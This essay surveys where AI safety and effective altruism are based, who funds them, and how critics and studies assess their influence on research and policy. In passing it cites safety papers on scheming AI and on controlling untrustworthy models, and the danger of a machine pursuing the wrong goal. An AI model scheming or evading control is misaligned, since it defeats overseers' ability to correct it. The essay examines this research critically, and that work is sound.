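Rethink Priorities' results on geography seem to conflict. In one analysis, it found that members in Britain and the rest of Europe rated AI risk particularly highly compared with members in the United States and elsewhere. In another, it tried to predict members' ratings from characteristics such as age, gender and engagement. Living in the United States appeared to matter at first, but the analysts dropped that variable because they decided the result was misleading.

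They found that ratings varied widely between countries and that the United States was similar to most of the others. A few countries with unusual answers, such as India and the Philippines, probably produced most of the apparent difference between America and everywhere else. Grouping all the other countries as "not America" hid this.

The two analyses can both be right, because British members may be slightly keener on AI than American ones even though living outside America makes no difference in general. The gap is small. On a score that subtracts members' ratings of near-term causes from their ratings of longtermist ones, British members scored about 0.18 points higher than Americans, while individuals within each country typically differed from their national average by about a point. In a randomly chosen pair of one British and one American member, the British member would have the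 higher score only about 55% of the time.

Among effective altruists, then, the worry is not peculiar to the Bay Area. If it were, American members should be more worried than European ones, since about a sixth of the Americans live there. The regional averages could still hide a difference between Bay Area members and other American members. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the general public in the Bay Area thinks differently about AI from other Californians, at least on work and the economy.

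In these results, engagement with the movement predicts concern about AI, but living in the country with most of the leading AI companies does not. This favours belonging to the community over living near the technology as an explanation for members' concern, though highly engaged members have probably also read more of the arguments. The results give little evidence about where the idea of AI risk came from. A member in London might have learned it from a blog written in Berkeley or from Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

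### The employers

Most effective altruists do not work on AI, so the location of AI-safety jobs has to be considered separately. In 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI-safety organisations or on the safety teams of larger organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the largest of these employers, with about 75 people. The European AI Office in Brussels had about 50. Anthropic in San Francisco, Google DeepMind in London and GovAI, a British policy institute, had about 40 each, and METR in Berkeley had 31. The Bay Area also had many smaller groups, including MATS, Constellation and Redwood Research. A rough sort of all the organisations by headquarters puts about a third of the staff in the Bay Area and about a quarter in Britain, although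 some organisations have staff in several countries.

AI safety work is much more concentrated in the Bay Area than effective altruism's membership is, but possibly less so than the AI industry. *AI Hiring Geography* (unitedideas, 2026), a job board's tally of its own listings, placed 48% of advertised AI jobs of all kinds in the Bay Area, 10% in New York and 5.6% in London. The job board may lean towards American employers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

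The total of 1,100 could be too high or too low. It comes from searching the web for organisations and estimating their staff, and one organisation appears twice. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. An academic objected that the total leaves out many people in universities and companies who work on safety without calling it that, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. If the search missed many of these institutes, the field is less Western than it appears.

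In the spring of 2026, MATS paid for a more thorough attempt to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes the difficulties. One funder held senior positions at four organisations and could easily have been counted four times, while the researcher doing the work, as a contractor, would not have been counted at all. One organisation trained young people to work on a range of global problems, and only 10% to 25% of its effort went to AI. The project does not seem to have produced a count by city for 2026 yet.

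Other evidence from 2026 suggests that Britain is catching up. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes the country's growing influence and adds in its headline that this capital is "not in Silicon Valley". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help.

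Britain's strength still depends partly on California. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models before release and relies on their goodwill. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding in London and that the boom is squeezing local start-ups. Anthropic already has over 200 staff in the city and is taking offices for 800, according to 150sec. Most of them may not work on safety, but those who do will answer to managers in San Francisco.

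### Who pays

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), the most detailed account of the field's funding, catalogues 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including 79 grants worth $764 million. Until about 2020, nearly all the money came from philanthropists, above all Open Philanthropy. Governments began funding the field in 2023, and the paper concludes that their money overtook philanthropy at about that time. Over two-thirds of the government total came from two British bodies, AISI and the state research agency ARIA.

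Over the whole period, the listed grants come to about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments, so any government lead must be limited to recent years. If governments do now provide most of the money, critics can no longer say that a few Californian fortunes sustain the field.

The two totals also measure different things. Much of the government total comes from budgets that ministers announced for several years ahead, such as Canada's $36.5 million over five years and Australia's $19.7 million over four. The philanthropic total is mostly grants for a particular recipient and year, and it omits some of Open Philanthropy's grants.

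Governments no longer lead once philanthropy since 2023 is counted more fully. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023 and $205 million in 2024 and 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, gave another $101 million over those three years, though perhaps not all of it went to AI. Together that is about $352 million, against at most $339 million from governments. The safest conclusion is that governments, which used to fund almost nothing, now match the philanthropists, and that more than one rich donor would have to withdraw before the field ran out of money.

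Neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The roughly $268 million that venture capitalists have invested in safety start-ups is also listed separately, because they expect a return. Both kinds of money come from people with a commercial interest in AI, so they reduce the field's dependence on effective altruists but not on the industry.

Researchers with no visible tie to the movement's institutions now write most AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. AI safety papers there rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of all papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), not counting the last of that year's conferences. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 (about 16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text.

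An AI model sorted these papers by title and abstract. Many are about making AI systems harder to trick or easier to understand, which people can work on without fearing a catastrophe. The search for links probably missed about a tenth of the authors' affiliations, but even if it had missed half the links, most of the 2026 papers would still have come from outside. Open Philanthropy remains the most common philanthropic funder in the acknowledgements, with 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next.

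### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Critics also say that people who work on AI safety rarely talk to those who study the harms of systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified each paper by whether its keywords came from one field or both, and each author by the keywords in all their papers. They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

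Their main measure was homophily:

homophily = (safety–safety ties + ethics–ethics ties) / all ties

For example, in an invented network of six researchers, three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, making three ties. One of the three ethics researchers has written papers with the other two, making two more. One safety researcher has also written a paper with one of the ethics researchers. Five of the six ties are within a field, so homophily is 83%.

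Three of the four ties involving a safety researcher stay within safety (75%), and two of the three ties involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics (67%). Both figures are lower than the overall one because the single tie between the fields is counted in each field's smaller total.

The real results are almost the same as in this example. Overall homophily was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of the ties would have stayed within a field, so the two fields are divided. But ethics researchers keep to themselves nearly as much as safety researchers do, so these figures are about as much reason to call AI ethics a closed circle as AI safety. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, ethics was slightly more insular, at 75.9% to safety's 74.4%.

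The divide is probably less sharp than the 83% figure makes it seem. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had keywords from both fields in their work. Someone who had written only about safety could never share a paper with someone who had written only about ethics, because that paper would have to belong to both fields or to neither. The ties across the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records, and the published percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller assigned each of those authors to one side. The method also creates some of the homophily. It assigns authors to fields based on their papers, so people who often write together tend to get the same label.

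The study's most striking finding is weaker still. According to its abstract, 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, which suggests that a few go-betweens connect the two fields. The detailed results instead give the figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most research networks depend on a few very prolific people, and this one would too even if there were no divide between safety and ethics.

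The share of researcher pairs that a short chain can connect is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a real but modest gap.

The network covers a much wider group than the community around Berkeley. The collection it was drawn from includes 9,634 authors who had written only about safety, more than ten times the number of technical staff at the field's organisations, so most of them probably have no connection to effective altruism. The network also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the community that Ahmed studied publishes much of its work. That community may be considerably more insular than the 73.5% figure for safety suggests.

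## The criticism that an elite's fears are presented as everyone's

Since 2021, the group's best-known critics have objected that it speaks for people who disagree with it. Membership surveys and staff counts cannot show this, only that the group is narrow. Most of these critics make several of the four claims at once but have good evidence for only one or two.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from inside the field

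The most careful version of this criticism came from two existential-risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to studying human extinction, though not to studying it. This approach ties the subject to transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they favour creating as many happy people as possible.

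Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A nuclear war that killed everyone would count, but so would a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp thought most people would find it strange to put these in the same category. A politician who hears that experts are worried about existential risk will probably think of nuclear war.

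Cremer and Kemp mainly argue that the field of existential risk is unrepresentative, and they are concerned with its values more than its fears. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field is concentrated, since most of it was in Oxford, Cambridge or the Bay Area and rich technology donors paid for much of it.

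They had much less evidence about everyone else. They admitted that nobody knew how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, but still concluded that the techno-utopian vision "appears to be a fringe position". They are probably right, because few people are likely to hold three uncommon beliefs at once. But they conceded that most people would want to avoid extinction, and that many moral theories give reasons to prevent it. Their argument therefore counts against Bostrom's vision of the future but has little bearing on the simpler fear that AI could kill the people alive today.

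Cremer described what happened before publication in a post, also called *Democratising Risk*, on the movement's forum. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She said some senior scholars tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She didn't know whether the fear was justified. MacAskill replied that he was sorry and offered to help find money for critical work. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for the organisation.

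This is some of the most direct evidence for the origin claim. If scholars silence one another because of guesses about what a funder wants, doubts can go unspoken even when the funder would have welcomed them. But the evidence is limited, because the scholars are anonymous and Cremer did not report that anyone lost a grant.

One commenter on the thread argued that bad criticism should eventually cost people their funding. Another replied that this gives funders a "huge and dictatorial responsibility". The second argument is stronger when one funder dominates a field, because funders will often think a criticism is bad if they disagree with it.

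Other readers criticized the paper itself, saying that it covered too much ground and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a say in a democracy. Cremer and Kemp had asked why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent, and one reader answered that about half of all children would die in it.

### Gebru's essay in Wired

Gebru criticized the movement more harshly in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published in Wired the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She called it an overwhelmingly white male group based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. The membership surveys support her on race and sex, but most members live outside the main hubs.

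More broadly, she argued that the movement's donors had set the priorities of AI research and so led companies to race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. OpenAI had promised to build AI that would benefit all of humanity. In 2020 it released GPT-3, a language model much larger than earlier ones, and other companies hurried to build even larger ones. Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and other researchers warned about this race in a 2021 paper. By Gebru's account, Google fired both her and Mitchell over the paper, but Google said that Gebru had resigned.

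Gebru also looked at where the money came from. Anthropic had raised $704 million, mostly from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The FTX Future Fund was sponsoring a safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. She had never seen such a large prize in any academic field. This funding is good evidence that the donors wanted to influence research, which they would probably not deny.

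Gebru's causal claim goes too far. Two of her examples of reckless releases are Meta's Galactica, a model for summarising scientific papers whose public demo lasted three days, and an image generator from the start-up Stability AI. Effective altruists founded neither company, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly ridiculed the fear that AI would take over. Ordinary competition explains both releases well enough. Gebru also counts Thiel and Musk among the movement's billionaires, partly because they spoke at its conferences in 2013 and 2015.

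Her charge that people who feared AI helped build it is much stronger. It is separate from the four claims, and some members also make it, including critics of the OpenAI grant.

When someone copied the essay to the movement's forum, three people discussed it. One wanted a database of "misinformation" about effective altruism. Another thought this would waste time and wrote that effective altruism was "in some ways essentially an elite movement" that hoped to appeal to smart people. The third thought Gebru was wrong about the movement's motives but right about the harms, and that the best rebuttal would be to work on those harms. Three comments are weak evidence about the movement as a whole, but the second commenter conceded much of the concentration claim.

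### The TESCREAL debate

In 2023, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that people, or the beings who succeed them, will transform themselves and spread into space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that Bostrom alone had ties to many of these groups, and that spelling out such ties person by person had made the paper they were writing unmanageable.

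Gebru and Torres published that paper in April 2024, in the same journal issue as Ahmed's study of the AI safety community. They wanted to know why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They trace much of the motivation to Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Gebru and Torres argue that many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people who want to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety procedures for such systems.

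Their argument combines the origin and representation claims, and part of the history is sound. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to the transhumanist circle of the 1990s, and the Singularity Institute grew out of it. Eugenics explains less of the concern about AI. Wiener described the central danger, a machine that pursues the wrong goal, in 1960 after considering draughts programs and factories. Such a machine would be dangerous whatever its designers thought about heredity. The philosopher Seth Lazar called TESCREAL "highly polemical" and said that it left out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging.

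The fullest reply came from Ozy Brennan, the blogger who had complained about the movement's introductory material. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, found some use in the TESCREAL idea. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Yet both assume that AI is one of the most important technologies ever and that intelligent life should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but agree that elections should decide who governs.

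Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he had never met a cosmist, although he was said to be great friends with them. The survey of members' priorities supports Brennan, since global poverty ranked about level with AI, and it is guilt by association to blame someone who buys malaria nets for the views of 1990s Extropians.

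The label also explains little about what people want to do. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build AGI, and Andreessen, who wants companies to build it quickly. On whether to build AGI, Gebru and Torres are closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen.

Brennan thought the main disagreement was factual, because people who believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy, and those who don't will worry more about something else. This seems right about most people who fear AI, but it doesn't address the criticism that money and friendship determined which forecasts people found believable.

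### Campaigners, watchdogs and the Global South

In October 2023, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress organised it with two digital rights groups. The signatories complained that the summit had shut out the workers and communities whom AI affected most, and that it concentrated on remote dangers from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or facing unfair treatment when applying for loans.

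The letter makes the representation and displacement claims, and anyone could check its evidence against the guest list and agenda. Unions also have a better right than most think tanks to speak for others, because their members can vote out the leaders. But the signatories called the danger remote, which assumes an answer to the question the two sides dispute. They also gave no evidence that their own members didn't fear a catastrophe.

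AI Now, a research institute in New York that studies the power of technology companies, directs its criticism mostly at the industry. Its June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, described AGI as "the argument to end all arguments". If a company is about to cure all diseases, or to build something that could end the world, then objections about electricity or working conditions look petty. This is a version of the displacement claim in which hopes for AI displace other concerns as much as fears do. It is convincing as an account of how companies use such promises, but evidence about market power cannot settle whether anyone can build AGI.

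Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the longtermists' method, in which even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs any concern about people today. They think such figures make guesses about AGI look more precise than they are. They also think the calculation looks neutral but favours whatever is easiest to count, so dignity and human rights tend to be left out.

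This criticism is strong against the calculation with 10^16 future people, but Müller and Spielkamp wrongly treat that calculation as the whole case. They write that the longtermist position can't recognise present harms as comparably important without giving up its core method. But people who expect a disaster soon don't need that method. Müller and Spielkamp also say that longtermist ethics conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models. This fits a company that funds some safety research, but not the people who want to halt the development of advanced AI, because a halt would threaten those business models more than most rules about bias would.

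Müller and Spielkamp give one detailed example of influence. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows access to a powerful office, but not what Katz advised or what Heinrich did differently as a result.

Critics writing about poorer countries object to both sides of the debate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions ranking them first. In other work, one of its authors has argued that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and that their framing also draws investment into a digital economy built on colonial injustices. Disinformation campaigns in Kenya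 did damage before language models existed. The paper adds that the usual focus on immediate harms does not fit the situation of poorer countries well either.

People in AI ethics can also speak for others without asking them. Of 4,226 ethics papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, only 42, or about 1%, had the Global South or decolonial perspectives as their main subject. The article's claim about investment is less well supported, because it would require showing that fears of extinction led investors to put in money.

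### Schmidt's "San Francisco Consensus"

Eric Schmidt, who was chief executive of Google for ten years, described the same local belief without meaning it as an attack. In April 2025, he called it the "San Francisco Consensus" because, he said, everyone who believed it was in San Francisco. The belief was that AI would replace most programmers within a year, match the best human minds in every field within three to five years, and soon afterwards surpass all of humanity combined.

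Schmidt took these forecasts seriously, so he had no reason to make them look parochial, and his remark is useful support for the concentration claim. But it was a joke by one well-connected man, not a survey finding. It was also about how fast AI will improve, so an optimist could agree with it. Fear of catastrophe is no weaker among British effective altruists than among American ones.

Schmidt's complaint that the rest of society did not understand what was coming counts slightly against the criticism that an elite presents its fears as everyone's. He was claiming that the consequences would affect everyone, while admitting that not everyone shared his belief.

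### Who may speak about a danger to everyone

People who fear AI often reply that a risk to everyone concerns everyone, whoever raises it first. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) makes this reply to an editorial in *Nature*, which had urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this standard, an AI catastrophe could be unlikely and still be worth discussing.

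The reply works against anyone who infers that a danger is unimportant because few people worry about it, but it is much weaker when applied to remedies. Cremer and Kemp cite an essay in which Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance of everyone to stop someone from using a future technology to destroy civilisation. Such a disaster would affect everyone, but so would the surveillance, and some people would rather take the risk. A small group can properly warn others of a danger, but it needs their agreement before deciding what they should give up to prevent it.

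Some people who issue the warnings have made the critics' case easier. Asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is equally true of malaria, war and every other problem, but it is a reason to work on extinction first only if extinction is fairly likely and the work can prevent it.

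Others see no need to choose between addressing present harms and existential risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that political and social damage from present AI systems can make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp similarly suggest that human rights violations weaken democracy, and that weak democracies then fail to cooperate against threats to humanity's survival. About half the authors in the co-authorship study had published on themes from both fields.

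Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about both. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people because warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure for regulation. They concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Such messages could bring the two camps together, but they could also revive the old complaint about malaria nets if campaigners who care mostly about extinction use unemployment to recruit people.

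### Does talk of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each step of the displacement claim. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, and the excitement distracts people from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did raise investment, that need not reduce work on current harms. The paper treats a version about technology executives as more plausible, since they could well distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead.

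Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening headlines change what ordinary people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They recorded their hypotheses in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

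Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would not differ. The fourth group read nothing. All participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

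Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, worry about AI's capacity for such harms rose by 0.18 points. People in all groups thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that the two would matter about equally if they happened.

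In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier drop was probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

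*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution is right, because the main results are ratings, which don't force people to choose between risks. Someone can rate ten dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for two hearings has to choose, and a student who writes a thesis on rogue AI won't write another on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but they based their main conclusion on the ratings. They measured reactions to five headlines in a single sitting, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The critics are also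 mainly concerned about a few thousand officials, editors and grantmakers, whom a sample of the public can't represent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

### What researchers publish

The best evidence about researchers comes from *Whose Safety?*, in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examined whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. An AI model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or none of these. A second pass removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

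| | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 |

Silva and Oduro stress that safety overtook ethics in 2025, but the ethics figures matter more for the claim that safety displaced ethics. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 2020 to 2025 while the conferences roughly tripled in size, so ethics took a larger share of the papers. Both fields grew together, which counts against the claim.

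Ethics did slightly worse at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, where its share of papers fell to 4.2% in 2025. The published counts imply that its share was probably about 3% in 2020, so it peaked between those years. Safety may have recently begun to displace ethics at these conferences. But about seven-eighths of all papers in 2025 were about neither subject, so many other topics were also competing for researchers' time.

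The safety papers also poorly match the image of a field obsessed with doomsday. Nearly three-quarters were about explaining how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with scheming AI, dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy models, or biological weapons. But much of the work on catastrophe appears on forums and in reports, which Silva and Oduro did not count.

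Their evidence on whose harm researchers study is more damaging. About 1% of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Several other papers found that toxic-language filters and similar safeguards particularly harm speakers of African American English. Although these safeguards are meant to make AI safer, the researchers presented the harm as an ethics problem. If safety researchers rarely study the people who use their systems, they may not notice when a safety measure hurts someone.

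Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people, against 78% of ethics abstracts, but their definitions exaggerate the contrast. They defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, and assigned most work on social bias to it. They did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction would not count as mentioning it.

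Silva and Oduro recognised part of this problem and added checks that did not depend on the labels. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. They also had a second AI model repeat parts of the sorting. Its labels matched the first model's well on race, but much less well on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. One of the two authors settled the disagreements alone, keeping the original label in 96 of 131 cases.

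Silva and Oduro's data show that researchers who say they protect humanity seldom study the people AI already harms. The data can't establish their further conclusion, that researchers separate catastrophe from bias according to whose harm is at stake and that severity plays no part. A pandemic made with AI's help would kill Black people too, and researchers might rank it above biased software simply because it could kill more people.

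### Money and company rules

The claim that AI safety displaces other causes is most plausible within a single donor's budget. Georgetown University's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* notes that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to reduce risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, though this compares a whole cause with one charity. Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away most of their fortune anyway, so a dollar they spend on AI safety is usually one that another cause won't get. If that dollar would otherwise have gone to malaria nets, the displacement claim is true of it, and members of the movement who think AI is more important would accept the trade.

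AI ethics and work on catastrophic AI risk mostly have different funders. Gebru's institute received $1 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after public interest in extinction surged. Funding for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These organisations are well known, and some smaller ones may have done worse, but the figures show no sign that fear of catastrophe was reducing the field's funding.

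Company rules are a better example of present harms getting less attention than possible catastrophes. Leading developers publish frameworks that define when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. According to *Whose Safety?*, these mostly cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination. A model that treated Black job applicants unfairly on a huge scale would not trigger them, though it might break the law or another company policy. It is also unclear whether companies would have adopted binding limits on discrimination if nobody had worried about catastrophe. But Nvidia's framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use, so one set of rules can address both present harms and catastrophic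 risks.

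## From Berkeley to Washington, 2023 to 2026

AI companies adopted those frameworks voluntarily. From 2023, people who feared a catastrophe also tried to get governments to act. They published statements, advised ministers, paid for staff in Congress and helped write a bill in California. They made a lot of progress in about eighteen months and then lost much of it. California's governor vetoed the bill, Donald Trump returned to office, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism.

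### The two statements of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning in Montreal. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. No company paused training.

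The letter warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and it cited the 2021 paper by Gebru, Mitchell and others on large language models. Mitchell nonetheless said that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy the year before, published a much shorter statement on May 30. Its one sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger.

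Hinton and Bengio had built their careers in Canadian universities long before effective altruism existed. The movement's money supported the organisers, but the most eminent signatories came from outside it, which counts against the strongest form of the concentration claim. The statement is also weak evidence for the representation claim, because the signatories said what the world's priorities should be, not what the public already thought. The March letter said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, although Musk, who signed it, was such a leader.

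Not everyone who feared AI wanted to slow it down. Amodei signed the May statement but not the March letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

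### The summit at Bletchley Park

Britain acted first, in June 2023, when Sunak's government put Ian Hogarth in charge of an AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the Financial Times two months earlier for slowing the race to "God-like AI". His advisory board included Bengio and Christiano, but also the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Center for AI Safety and METR, then called ARC Evals, were among the taskforce's first partners.

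The week before the summit, Sunak repeated the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war in a speech, then told people they need not lose sleep over the risk yet. At Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. The declaration also covered bias and privacy, which addressed part of the complaint in the civil society letter, but not its objection to the guest list. Sunak then turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

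A few people close to the movement had helped shape British government policy within months. They did so fairly openly, since Hogarth had published his views before Sunak appointed him, and ministers answered to Parliament for the result. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in 2024 kept the institute, so its survival did not depend on one prime minister's advisers. The United States set up a similar institute, and Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. The Trump administration later dropped "safety" from its name.

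### Fellows, grants and draft laws

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped create. Fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum with the heads of technology companies. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, a hostile blog post on Naked Capitalism, quotes Bordelon's article at length.

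Congressional offices have few staff and often nobody who understands machine learning, so they readily welcome fellows whose salaries someone else pays. Fellows summarise the issue for the senator, suggest whom to invite to a hearing and draft parts of a bill. The senator still decides, but a busy senator chooses mainly from the options that staff present. A donor can influence those options without telling fellows what to write, by funding only people who already worry about catastrophe.

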